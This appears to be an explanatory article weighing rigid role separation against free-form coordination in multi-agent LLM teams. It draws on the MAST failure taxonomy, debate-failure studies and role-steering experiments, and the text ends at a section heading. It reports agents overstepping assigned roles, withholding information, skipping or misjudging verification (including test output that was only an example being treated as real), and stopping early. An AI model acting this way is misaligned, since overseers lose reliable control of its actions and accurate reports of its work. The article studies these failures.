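# Does rigid role separation make multi-agent LLM systems safer or more brittle?

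## Agent teams, fixed roles and the two sides of the argument

A multi-agent system is a set of software agents that exchange messages or share files to complete one task. In an LLM system, each agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, running in a loop. The model starts with instructions, a memory of the conversation and tools such as web search or code execution. It picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again until the task ends or the loop reaches a limit.

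Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe such an agent as a model plus a "harness", meaning all the software around the model. The harness determines what information reaches the model, which actions it can take, where its records are kept and how the outcome is checked. A designer can therefore put a rule in the instructions, which the model might not follow, or in the harness, where the rule holds whatever text the model produces.

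A system with several agents also needs a way to divide the work. A role is the function an agent has in the team, such as planning or checking. Under rigid role separation, the designer fixes these functions before the task starts, and no agent may perform another's. In a free-form setup, the agents share the task and the conversation and decide among themselves who does what. Many real systems fall between the two.

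### One bug, two teams

Suppose a small firm's invoicing program prints the wrong due date for some customers, so an invoice due on 3 April shows 4 March. One file reads dates in, and another prints them on the invoice.

The rigid team has a planner, an executor and a verifier. The planner reads the complaint and the code and writes a plan, but it cannot edit anything. The plan is a form with three fields: the file to change, the change to make and the test that should pass afterwards. The executor edits only the file listed in the plan. The verifier runs the test and either releases the repair or sends it back.

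The free-form team consists of three copies of the same model with the same tools and one shared conversation. One agent suggests that the date reader is at fault. Another has already opened the printing code and posts a suspicious line from it. The third starts editing. Any of them can propose that the work is ready.

It is easy to imagine how either team could fail. Suppose the rigid team's planner blames the date reader for a bug that is in the printing code. The executor may have enough information to tell that the plan is wrong, but the form has no field for saying so, and the executor's permissions don't cover the other file. In the free-form team, two agents might repair the same function at the same time in incompatible ways, and the second save would overwrite the first. The test might also go unrun because each agent took another's message as a promise to run it.

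Researchers have built teams that are nearly free-form. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) includes a "dynamic group chat" in which agents share one context and speak in no set order. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) goes further in removing job descriptions. Its three agents all get the same short prompt, which contains only the information that each belongs to a team of three working on the problem together and an instruction to carry on. Both designs still have some structure. In the group chat, a manager component repeatedly picks the next speaker, collects the reply and broadcasts it to everyone. Yang and colleagues' agents speak in a fixed order, and the third one's agreement decides whether the team submits an answer.

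### Where fixed roles came from

The current frameworks mostly date from 2023. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues paired two agents in conversation and gave each a role, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer who together build a trading bot. The trader plans and gives instructions, the programmer carries them out, and only the trader can declare the task done. The roles were written into the agents' prompts, which included the line "Never flip roles!" because the programmer sometimes started giving orders and the trader followed them. This is an early case of role drift, in which an agent does work that belongs to another role or stops doing its own. Li and colleagues also set a rule to end the conversation if the programmer began giving instructions.

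*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) models its agent team on a software company. It divides development into design, coding and testing, and divides each phase into small subtasks. Two agents handle each subtask, one instructing and one responding, and they talk until they agree. The next phase receives the agreed result but not the conversation that produced it. The one exception to the fixed roles is that an agent given a vague instruction can briefly reverse them and ask its instructor for detail, such as the exact name of a missing software library, before it answers.

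In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) applied the company analogy more strictly. Their system has five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. The roles follow standard operating procedures, the written routines human firms use to pass work between departments. The product manager writes a requirements document, the architect turns it into a design, and so on. Each role has its own tools and output format, and an agent starts only once every document it depends on has arrived. Hong and colleagues argue that free conversation between models invites idle chatter and distorts information, as in the party game where a whispered sentence changes as it goes round the room. They argue that a document with required sections leaves less room for either.

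AutoGen uses conversation instead of fixed roles as its general building block, but it can support fixed roles too. Wu and colleagues used it to build a quite rigid coding team, in which a "Writer" produces code, a "Safeguard" checks whether it is safe, and a "Commander" runs it only after the Safeguard clears it.

Roles in software agents are older than language models. *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, 1999) compares a role to an office such as prime minister, which exists separately from whoever holds it. The paper defines a role by its responsibilities, permissions and protocols (set patterns for interacting with other roles). Its worked example is a "coffee filler", which is permitted to check whether the machine is empty and to change the record of the coffee stock, and is responsible for never letting that stock run out.

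Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, treated a role as a set of constraints that an agent accepts when it joins a group. They distinguished three links between roles: knowing about another agent, being able to communicate with it, and having authority over it. Authority implies being able to communicate, which in turn implies knowing about the other agent, but the reverse doesn't hold. An agent also cannot hold two roles at once unless the designer has declared them compatible. Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003), in *Agent/Group/Roles*, added a boundary, so that two agents can communicate only if they belong to the same group. They used "organizational structure" to mean whatever persists as individual agents join and leave.

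By 2005, researchers had described hierarchies, teams, coalitions, markets and several other forms of multi-agent organization, each with its own strengths and weaknesses (Horling and Lesser, 2005, *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*). The roles in many LLM systems look rather rudimentary by comparison. Yang and colleagues call a role prompt the degenerate case of the older models because it states duties and prohibitions in prose but has no means of enforcing them.

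### The five parts of a role

"Rigid role" bundles together several design choices. At least five of them can vary separately.

| Part | What it settles | Rigid bug-repair team | Free-form team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the prompt tells an agent to do and not do | Three different prompts | One prompt for all |
| Permissions | Which tools and files an agent can use | Planner reads, executor edits one file, verifier runs tests | Every agent reads, edits and tests |
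| Message format | What shape a message must have | A plan with three required fields | Ordinary prose |
| Communication route | Who can send to whom, and who reads what | Planner to executor to verifier, with rejections going back | Every agent reads everything |
| Decision rights | Who may approve, submit, stop or send work back | Verifier only | Any agent, or whatever they agree on |

Instructions alone produce a prompted role. The other four parts can also be written as sentences in a prompt, but when software upholds them, the role is an enforced one. For example, "Only the verifier may release the repair" might be a line of text that all three agents read, or the harness might offer the release command only to the verifier. For messages, the enforced version is a typed interface, a fixed format that software checks, rejecting whatever does not fit. Yang and colleagues stop their planner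 from solving the whole problem itself by giving it a form with no field for an answer.

Changing one part of a team can unintentionally change another. In that same design, the executor receives only the completed form and the problem, not the planner's raw text, so a stricter format also limits what the executor can read. To tell the two changes apart, Yang and colleagues built another version that restores the shared history. Their role-free team deletes the job descriptions but keeps one important decision right and the route, so "without roles" there means something narrower than the free-form column of the table.

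### Chains, stars and the word "hierarchical"

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. In a chain, each agent passes work to the next. In a star, every message goes through one coordinator. In a mesh, every agent can message every other. A chain or a star of *n* agents needs *n* − 1 links, while a full mesh needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so a team of ten needs 9 links as a chain or star and 45 as a mesh. With only three agents, a chain and a star have the same links and differ in whether the middle agent coordinates the other two or just does the second step.

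"Flat" and "hierarchical" are more ambiguous, because they describe authority as well as how agents are connected. A flat system has no agent in charge of the others, while a hierarchical one has layers, with upper agents directing lower ones. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) puts control and communication on separate axes for this reason. Some systems force messages up and down a tree, while others have a chain of command but let agents talk more freely. AutoGen's group chat shows how much control and communication can differ. Every message passes through the manager, as in a star, but every agent reads every message, as in a mesh.

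Researchers do not apply the labels consistently either. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how LLM agents communicate, classes ChatDev as "hierarchical" because its designers, coders and testers work under senior management agents. Qian and colleagues, who built ChatDev, describe it as a chain of two-agent conversations. The survey classes MetaGPT as a "team", although its documents move between agents much as they would on an assembly line. A finding that "hierarchical" systems do better or worse therefore means little unless the reader knows what each agent could read and which agents could overrule others.

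### What "safer" and "brittle" mean

People who call a multi-agent design safer may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- **Fewer conflicts between agents.** They do not overwrite each other's work, issue contradictory orders or duplicate a step. In the invoicing example, two agents never edit the same function at once.
- **Containment of faults.** One agent's mistake, or one corrupted message, stays where it arose. A wrong plan does not become a wrong repair and then a wrong invoice.
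- **Resistance to harmful requests.** The team declines to do damage on a user's behalf, including when the request arrives in innocent-looking pieces.
- **Work that a person can audit.** Someone can find out afterwards which agent made which decision and on what information. Qian and colleagues offer the chain's inspectable intermediate results as an advantage of ChatDev, and Wu and colleagues list traceable decisions among the ethical requirements for systems like AutoGen.

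Giving each agent only a fragment of the task may keep a fault from spreading, but it may also prevent any agent from seeing what the fragments add up to.

Safety also differs from usefulness. Wooldridge and colleagues borrow a distinction from software engineering between safety properties, which require that "nothing bad happens", and liveness properties, which require that "something good happens". An invoicing team that never releases a repair meets the safety requirement, because it never releases a bad one, but it fails the liveness requirement.

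A design is brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions differ from what the designer expected, such as when a bug spans two files, a message is lost, an agent stops responding or a first answer turns out wrong. Brittleness differs from poor performance. For example, one hypothetical team might repair 80 of every 100 ordinary bugs but only 30 of every 100 unusual ones, while another repairs 60 and 55. The first team is far more brittle, but it repairs more bugs overall as long as unusual ones make up less than about 44 percent of the work.

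How the drop happens also matters. A team that halts with an error message when the plan does not fit has failed visibly. If it instead releases the wrong repair and reports success, the failure is silent, meaning that there is no error signal when it happens. A design can therefore be both safer and more brittle, for instance if it stops whenever something unforeseen happens.

### The argument for rigid roles

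1. Many failures of agent teams come from agents interfering with one another.
2. Fixed roles stop this interference.
3. What a team loses by fixing its roles is smaller than what it gains.

So, the argument concludes, fixed roles make a team safer and more reliable overall.

The first premise predates LLMs. Ferber and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Jennings, criticise systems in which any agent may contact any other and each manages its own relations. They argue that interactions in such systems become unpredictable, and that unwanted behaviour can emerge that nobody could foresee by looking at the individual agents. For LLM teams, testing the premise requires a count of failures by cause, such as the failure taxonomy MAST supplies. The premise holds only if interference between agents causes a large share of failures. If most failures come from a model getting its own step wrong,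 fixed roles can prevent fewer of them.

Whether the second premise holds depends on which of the five parts the designer has fixed. An executor without the release command cannot release anything, but one that has the command and is only instructed by its prompt not to use it could still do so. In Li and colleagues' study, the pairs of agents that flipped roles had all been assigned those roles by prompt.

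Hübner and colleagues describe three sets of behaviours that help explain the third premise. *E* is everything the agents could do in their environment, *P* is the behaviours that serve the system's purpose, and *S* is the behaviours that the organisation's structure allows. A good structure makes the overlap of *E* and *S* closer to *P* than *E* alone was, so the agents have less room to go wrong and a smaller space to search. But the structure may also exclude some behaviours in *P*, like the executor's edit to the printing code. The third premise assumes that these are few or that losing them does little harm.

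### The argument against

1. Teams catch errors largely through agents that see the whole task.
2. Fixed roles take that view away.
3. Designers cannot foresee the right division of work.

The argument against fixed roles is that they let through mistakes that a team with looser roles would have caught, and that they work worst on tasks nobody planned for.

The invoicing bug shows why the first premise is appealing. A verifier that reads only the plan and the edited file can confirm that the edit matches the plan, but it must also read the customer's complaint to tell whether the plan was based on a misreading. Defenders of fixed roles dispute how widely this point applies. Hong and colleagues think that access to everything overloads agents, so they have each role subscribe only to the documents it needs. Qian and colleagues pass on results without the surrounding conversation for much the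 same reason. The disagreement is about whether extra context helps a model notice errors or distracts it from its own job, and the answer probably varies with the model and the length of the task.

The second premise is true of only some rigid designs, because an agent with a fixed function can still have a broad view. MetaGPT keeps its documents in a common pool from which any agent can retrieve what it needs, and a designer could let the verifier read every message without letting it edit anything. But an agent that sees a problem can do little about it if it has no right to act on it and no field in which to report it. A defender of rigid roles who gives up the narrow view may therefore have to loosen the message format or the decision rights as well.

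On foresight, Moore grants that fixed roles simplify design and let an engineer build domain knowledge into each role, but warns that such a system may adapt poorly if an agent fails or the mix of tasks shifts. In the terms of Hübner and colleagues, the designer draws *S* once, while *P* changes with every task. They also point out that an organisation consisting only of stored plans can't help its agents when no plan applies, but that without stored plans, agents have to work out how to cooperate afresh each time and lose whatever they learned from the last job.

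Hong and colleagues could reply that human firms have already done the foreseeing, since standard procedures distil long experience of how to divide software work. It is doubtful, though, that this experience transfers to machines. People in a firm specialise partly because nobody can master every job, whereas the planner, executor and reviewer in Yang and colleagues' experiments all run on the same model and so start with the same abilities. Dividing such a team by skill has little benefit, so the case for roles has to rest on what each agent can see, change and decide.

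The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for rigid roles is mostly about permissions and decision rights, which stop one agent from interfering with another's work, while the case against them is mostly about routes and message formats, which control what an agent can find out and report. A team could restrict editing but let its agents communicate freely, and both sides might accept that. They do disagree about how large the losses are on each side. For the invoicing program, settling that means counting both the repairs that two agents would have overwritten and the bad plans that a better-informed agent would have caught, then comparing them.

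## What the failure studies count and which failures roles could prevent

The fullest evidence on how often agents in a team interfere with one another comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), who collected 1,642 traces (complete run logs) from seven agent frameworks. They labelled the traces using a list of 14 recurring failures, which they named the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

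ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 (the current name of AutoGen) supply 83 percent of the traces, so the results mostly describe teams that write small programs, such as a chess game, or answer maths and general-knowledge questions. Among the other frameworks, HyperAgent has a planner that directs agents to search, edit and run code. The AppWorld team has a supervisor that directs one agent per app, such as e-mail or Spotify. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose teams. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 percent, depending on the framework and its tasks.

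### How Cemri and colleagues built the list

Six annotators first read about 150 traces from five of the frameworks, without a prepared list of failures. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The annotators noted what went wrong, compared cases across systems and stopped when further traces added nothing new.

Three annotators then labelled the same five traces separately, talked through their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, with new traces each time. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

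κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.88 is based on very few traces, and the annotators had just spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, so people new to the definitions might agree less. On two systems that weren't used to develop the list, human agreement was 0.79.

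OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. When given a few human-labelled examples, it agreed with the human experts at a kappa of 0.77. By the experts' standard, about one in six of the labels it assigned was wrong, and it missed nearly a quarter of the labels they had assigned. Its labels are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but the exact figure for a rare failure is unreliable.

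### The fourteen failures

| Category | Failure mode | What the agent does | Share of labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | Ignores a stated requirement | 11.8 |
| System design | Disobeying the role | Oversteps or neglects its assigned job | 1.5 |
| System design | Step repetition | Redoes finished work needlessly | 15.7 |
| System design | Loss of history | Forgets recent messages and reverts to an earlier state | 2.8 |
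| System design | Unaware of when to stop | Carries on after the task should have ended | 12.4 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | Restarts the dialogue without reason | 2.2 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification | Acts on unclear or missing information | 6.8 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | Drifts to a different problem | 7.4 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Withholding information | Keeps back something another agent needs | 0.85 |
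| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | Disregards advice or results from a colleague | 1.9 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning–action mismatch | Reasons towards one action and takes another | 13.2 |
| Verification | Premature termination | Stops before the work is complete | 6.2 |
| Verification | No or incomplete verification | Skips a check or part of it | 8.2 |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | Checks the work but misjudges it | 9.1 |

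Cemri and colleagues describe these figures as prevalence, but they add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the failure labels. The 15.7 percent for step repetition is therefore its share of labels, not the share of runs that contained it. One run can have several labels, and successful runs have them too. System design accounts for 44 percent of labels, misalignment for 32 percent and verification for 24 percent.

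Role disobedience averages only 1.5 percent of failures, but its frequency varies widely between models. The annotating model found it in 4 of 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and in 45 with CodeLlama-7B, a much smaller model. On average, step repetition is ten times as common as role disobedience, and the two kinds of poor checking together make up 17.3 percent of failures.

The category names also don't reliably show whether a second agent contributed to a failure. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench*, applied MAST to 310 runs in which a single agent investigated computer-system outages. Reasoning–action mismatch, which MAST classifies as "inter-agent misalignment", appeared in 92 percent of the failed runs with the model Kimi-K2, where division of labour between agents could not have caused it.

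Only three of the 14 modes require a second agent by definition: disobeying a role, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. They account for about 4 percent of labels. The total rises to 11 percent if we include failing to ask for clarification, which could involve either another agent or the user. This seems to weaken the claim that interference causes many failures.

But that conclusion is hard to draw from these counts, because most of these systems already assign roles, and any interference that roles prevent would be missing from the traces. The counts therefore can't show how much more would go wrong without roles. MAST also has no mode for two agents overwriting each other's work, perhaps because agents in most of the frameworks take turns.

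### Sorting the failures by what roles could do

The counts can still help answer the narrower question of which remaining failures stricter roles might prevent. Cemri and colleagues did not sort their failure modes this way, so the sorting below is inferred from their definitions and examples, not measured. It assumes enforced roles, not prompted ones.

| Likely effect of enforced roles and typed messages | Failure modes | Share of labels |
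|---|---|---|
| Could prevent | Disobeying the role, unaware of when to stop, conversation reset, premature termination | 22% |
| Mostly leave alone | Disobeying the task, step repetition, loss of history, derailment, reasoning–action mismatch, no or incomplete verification | 59% |
| Could worsen | Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, ignoring input, incorrect verification | 19% |

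These failures mostly concern who may end the work and what happens next, and roles could prevent them because software can control both. It can reserve the stop command for one agent and block a return to a finished phase. The AppWorld agent team often stopped too early, and Cemri and colleagues suspect that its lack of a predefined workflow made the end of a task hard to recognise.

The opposite failure occurred in AG2. A maths problem about ribbon and gift bows lacked the numbers needed to solve it. The assistant pointed this out repeatedly, and each time its partner sent the same reply telling it to continue. The partner already had a fixed role, but the assistant had no way to report "this problem has no solution" and end the conversation. A typed message could provide one. Stopping rules like this work best when software can test the stopping condition, and it is much easier to check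 that a test has passed than that a game is fun or complete.

Role separation does little to prevent these mistakes, because an agent can make most of them while doing exactly its own job. ChatDev, for example, was asked for a word game that picks a new word each day without a fixed word bank, but it still produced a program with a fixed list. Giving the programmer a narrower job would not obviously have helped.

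Step repetition is the hardest failure mode to classify. Giving each step one owner makes two agents less likely to do the same step, but a single agent can still repeat its own. With the Qwen model, step repetition appeared in 35 of 100 MetaGPT runs and 96 of 100 ChatDev runs, which suggests that structure matters a great deal. But with CodeLlama it appeared in 99 of 100 and 97 of 100, which suggests that structure hardly matters. Counting step repetition as preventable would raise the preventable share of labels from 22 to 38 percent.

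Missing or incomplete verification belongs here because a verifier role guarantees only that an agent looks at the work. ChatDev has reviewers and testers, but one of its chess programs passed review because the code compiled, without any agent checking it against the rules of chess.

Stricter roles could worsen the remaining failures, which happen when an agent lacks information or doesn't use it. In one HyperAgent run, a navigator was assigned to find the code behind a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. It also worked out a possible repair but sent the planner only the code. The annotators recorded this as both disobeying the role, because designing repairs was not the navigator's job, and withholding information. Stricter enforcement might have prevented the first failure by stopping the navigator from thinking about a repair, but that would have left the team worse off.

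Later in the same run, the executor noted that its test output was "just an example", and the planner thanked it for running the test. A message format with a field that only the real test program can fill would have prevented this misunderstanding. Typed messages can therefore help agents pass on information that the designer expected them to need, while making it harder to pass on anything else.

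Requiring agents to communicate also does not ensure that they use what they are told. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) examines agents that can consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, imposing consultation from outside the agent led to a substantial number of failures in which the agent ignored the advice. Incorrect verification is in this group because a rigid role can give the verifier too narrow a view, as in the invoicing example.

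A finer count gives little evidence that badly formed messages cause much trouble. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) checked 1,048 of the MAST traces and 780 others step by step for errors that did not by themselves decide the result. Malformed output made up 0.2 percent of these errors, and misunderstandings of the task, role or setting made up 2.8 percent. Failed tool calls and wrong actions together made up 47.5 percent. A typed interface that checks only whether a message is well formed would have caught very few of these errors. It might catch more if it required particular content, such as evidence that a test ran.

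### What happened when the structure changed

Cemri and colleagues compared MetaGPT and ChatDev on the same programming tasks, both running on GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer system design and inter-agent misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. The researchers suggest that MetaGPT's standard operating procedures keep agents to their specifications, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases catch more faulty work.

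MetaGPT and ChatDev both have fixed roles, so comparing them cannot show what roles do. The result is consistent with the view that required documents reduce drift and that checking needs its own stage, but the systems also differ in their prompts, message routes and number of conversations. The pattern also changes with the model. With Qwen, the published counts add up to 130 verification failures for MetaGPT and 29 for ChatDev, a far larger gap than with GPT-4o. With CodeLlama, MetaGPT had fewer than ChatDev, 137 against 161.

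Cemri and colleagues also changed ChatDev and ran it on 32 programming tasks. They had noticed that its chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed, so they gave the final say to the more senior agent. Success rose by 9.4 percentage points. A second change, which they describe as a check against the task's high-level goal, brought a gain of 15.6 points.

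| ChatDev version | Success on 32 tasks | Tasks solved | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 8 | |
| Revised role prompts | 34.4% | 11 | 38% |
| Revised structure | 40.6% | 13 | 63% |

These gains amount to three and five extra tasks. Even if the revised structure solved every task that the original had solved, five gains and no losses would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time (2 × ½⁵). Three gains and no losses would arise by chance 25 percent of the time. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the original scored 89.6 percent, and the two changes raised this only to 90.3 and 91.5 percent.

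It is also unclear which part of each change helped. The revised prompts gave the chief executive authority to end conversations, but they also told the tester to look for edge cases and not settle for superficial ones. The second change replaced ChatDev's one-way sequence with a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, or after a maximum number of rounds. This set a stricter rule for who could declare the work finished but let work return to earlier stages, so it made the system more rigid in one way and less rigid in another.

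An experiment with AG2 comes closer to testing roles. In the original version, one agent solved maths problems with Python code and another prompted it to continue. Cemri and colleagues tried a better prompt with a verification section and, separately, a team of a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, in which only the verifier could end the conversation. They ran each version six times on 200 problems.

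| AG2 version | Accuracy with GPT-4 | Accuracy with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three specialised roles | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The three-role team did no better than the improved prompt with either model, and with GPT-4 its gain over the original was not statistically significant. Yet MAST failure labels fell more with the three-role team than with the improved prompt. Fewer failure labels do not necessarily mean more correct answers, so the comparison of MetaGPT and ChatDev also calls for caution.

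Adding roles can also create new ways to fail. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes software that derives a separate list of failures for each system from its traces. The software listed 13 role-specific failures for a competitive-programming team with differentiated roles, and none for a simple solver and verifier. When an automated search redesigned a team for Olympiad problems and added roles, the role-specific share of failure detections rose from 39.8 to 46.9 percent. The team's accuracy also rose, from 84.6 to 91.9 percent, so the redesign was evidently worthwhile in that case despite the new failures.

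### What MAST cannot settle

MAST's models date from 2023 to early 2025, and most of the traces come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most frameworks ran on different tasks, so ranking them by their failures would be a mistake. None of the experiments kept the model, tools, information and prompts constant while adding or removing roles.

MAST's list also omits many failures that occur in practice. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 1,196 failures from public software projects on GitHub and found that 63 percent were of types not in MAST. Many involved tools, external services or infrastructure. Their collection includes single-agent systems, and developers may be more likely to report a broken connection than confused communication between agents, so the share of failures outside MAST could be lower in multi-agent systems. Still, the 22 percent of labels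 that roles might prevent covers only failures MAST can describe, so the preventable share of all failures is probably smaller.

### Failures in debates between agents

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a taxonomy by Pitre, Hou and colleagues from October 2026, looks more closely at communication in teams of three, five or seven agents that debate a question. In most setups, the agents answer independently, then read one another's answers and explanations and may change their own answers, for up to five rounds. Of 7,300 runs on eight datasets, 3,543 ended with a wrong result. The paper analyses the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

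The taxonomy began with six broad classes of failure. A language model summarised each failed debate and proposed short tags with supporting evidence. Software merged near-duplicates and grouped the tags that fitted no existing label, and a second model reviewed those groups for new labels. To test the taxonomy, three people each described what had gone wrong in 200 debates without seeing it. About 98 percent of the errors they identified fitted one of the six classes.

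| Class | Example | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | Agents keep a wrong interpretation after someone corrects it | 95% |
| Consensus or decision | Agents agree before checking the answer | 83% |
| Coordination | A moderator picks a poor answer | 53% |
| Tools or evidence | Agents fail to find or use a relevant fact | 45% |
| Reasoning | An agent misreads the question | 43% |
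| Communication | An agent contributes nothing useful | 14% |

A debate can belong to several classes. The 95 percent for recovery is unsurprising, because a debate that runs for several rounds and ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors occurred in 35 percent of both groups, while agents agreed too early in 71 percent of the failed debates and 20 percent of the successful ones. But the labelling model was given the outcome of the failed debates when it summarised them and not the outcome of the successful ones, so the real gap may be smaller.

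Explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures. A hierarchy made groups switch answers less often but did not reduce failures overall. Letting agents retrieve supporting text had a much larger effect, cutting the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two datasets whose questions require several facts.

The accuracy figures for those two datasets suggest that roles can do harm when they restrict this access. In the role-based teams, only agents with certain roles could read the supporting text, while in other teams every agent could. The role-based team scored lower in seven of eight comparisons and the same in the other. With three agents on MuSiQue, for example, it scored 39 percent against 53 percent. This supports the worry about narrow views, although the teams' prompts also differed.

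Pitre and colleagues also tried to predict errors one round before they began. They trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, on patterns such as how often agents changed their answers, but not on the text of the messages. They tested it on 304 debates, half of them successful, and compared it with a baseline that never issued a warning.

| Error to predict | Accuracy with no warnings | Accuracy of the model | Share of errors caught in advance |
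|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 56% | 66% | 69% |
| Failing to resolve a disagreement | 55% | 58% | 70% |
| Failing to recover after an agent gives no answer | 69% | 89% | 74% |

The third error is fairly easy to predict because an agent has already declined to answer. For unresolved disagreements, using the model is barely better than never giving a warning. All three errors were about as common in debates that ended correctly as in those that didn't, so a warning is of little use in predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. Pitre and colleagues suggest rechecking the evidence or questioning an agent again after a warning, but they did not test whether this improves results.

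### Whether newer models change the picture

The debate study is recent, but its agents ran on small and medium-sized open-weight models, and it did not cover teams that build software through shared files. It therefore adds a different kind of task to those MAST covers more than it updates MAST's results.

Evidence from newer models suggests that verification is still a weakness. In Sebin and colleagues' outage investigations, incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports rates for the same three models, probably from overlapping data. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because any agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it has verified incorrectly. Step repetition, the largest single item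 in MAST's count, may often be harmless. It was also common in successful runs, and an engineer investigating an outage has good reason to look at the same measurement twice.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The agents worked for different people or organisations, and software kept each agent's documents and tools separate. In more than 2,500 runs, the researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

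Lead agents also reported documents as "not provided" without ever contacting the colleague who had them. Whether they asked depended mostly on whether the task instructions said who had the material. These agents were more separate than members of an ordinary team, and some had opposing interests. But the same failure can happen when a designer divides information between roles and assumes that capable models will know when to ask for it.

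## Whether agents keep to their roles and what enforcement changes

Role disobedience was rare in the MAST traces overall, but common with one small model. Two papers from October and November 2026 measured role drift directly and tested ways to reduce it without taking away any of the agents' tools.

### How often agents overstep a prompted role

In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) count an agent as overstepping if it does work that the instructions assign to another role. Suggestions and criticism don't count, so a code reviewer can tell the programmer to add a menu, but it oversteps if it posts a rewritten program. GPT-4o, given all the role descriptions, labelled each agent's output. On a sample that humans also labelled, it agreed with them 96 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the role.

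The researchers ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on 1,200 requests for small programs. At least one agent overstepped its role in 42.7 percent of ChatDev tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and in 25.3 percent of MetaGPT tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. Both are small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ChatDev rate was only a little lower, at 35.8 percent.

A few roles account for most of the drift. In another 2,000 programming tasks, ChatDev's chief executive overstepped in 35.7 percent, its chief product officer in 31.9 percent and its code reviewer in 18.5 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for its programmer. MetaGPT's product manager and project manager overstepped in 19.2 and 15.7 percent of tasks, compared with 0.6 percent for its engineer. Perhaps these models tend to start writing the program whatever their role is, which wouldn't take a programmer out of its role.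 But that wouldn't explain why ChatDev's chief technology officer overstepped in only 1.2 percent of tasks.

ChatDev tasks in which agents overstepped their roles scored 21 percent lower on quality and took 86 percent longer. Overstepping may have caused these results, or difficult tasks may have caused both the overstepping and the poor results. The quality score is also rather crude. It averages whether the code is free of placeholders, whether it runs, and how similar its text is to the request, as measured by a language model. A program could score well and still produce incorrect output, such as the wrong due date on an invoice.

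### Steering agents back into their roles

Better evidence on whether overstepping does harm comes from preventing it and seeing what happens. Yang, Li and colleagues did this by changing the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it writes. They first ran the model on the same inputs with and without a role's instructions and averaged the difference in activations. This gave a vector *v* that points towards the role. They then trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the current activations *h*, the probability *p* that the agent is overstepping. At each step of writing, software replaces *h* with

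*h*′ = *h* + *αpv*

where *α* sets the overall strength. The push towards the role is strong when overstepping looks likely and close to zero when it doesn't. The table compares this with other remedies, using ChatDev and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality (0 to 1) | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 42.7% | 0.755 | 341 |
| Prompts plus one good and one bad example | 25.9% | 0.813 | 294 |
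| A judge that sends overstepping replies back | 15.3% | 0.811 | 461 |
| Fine-tuning on in-role replies | 11.5% | 0.830 | 228 |
| Steering, adjusted by the classifier | 7.8% | 0.838 | 211 |
| Steering at constant strength | 5.9% | 0.821 | 207 |

Every remedy reduced overstepping and raised quality, so overstepping probably does some harm in these systems. But quality didn't rise in proportion to the drop in overstepping. Adding two examples to the prompt achieved about 70 percent of the best quality gain, though agents still overstepped in a quarter of tasks. Constant steering reduced overstepping the most but didn't produce the best programs, because it disturbed agents that were already doing their jobs and sometimes made them write nonsense.

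### Checking each message against a role contract

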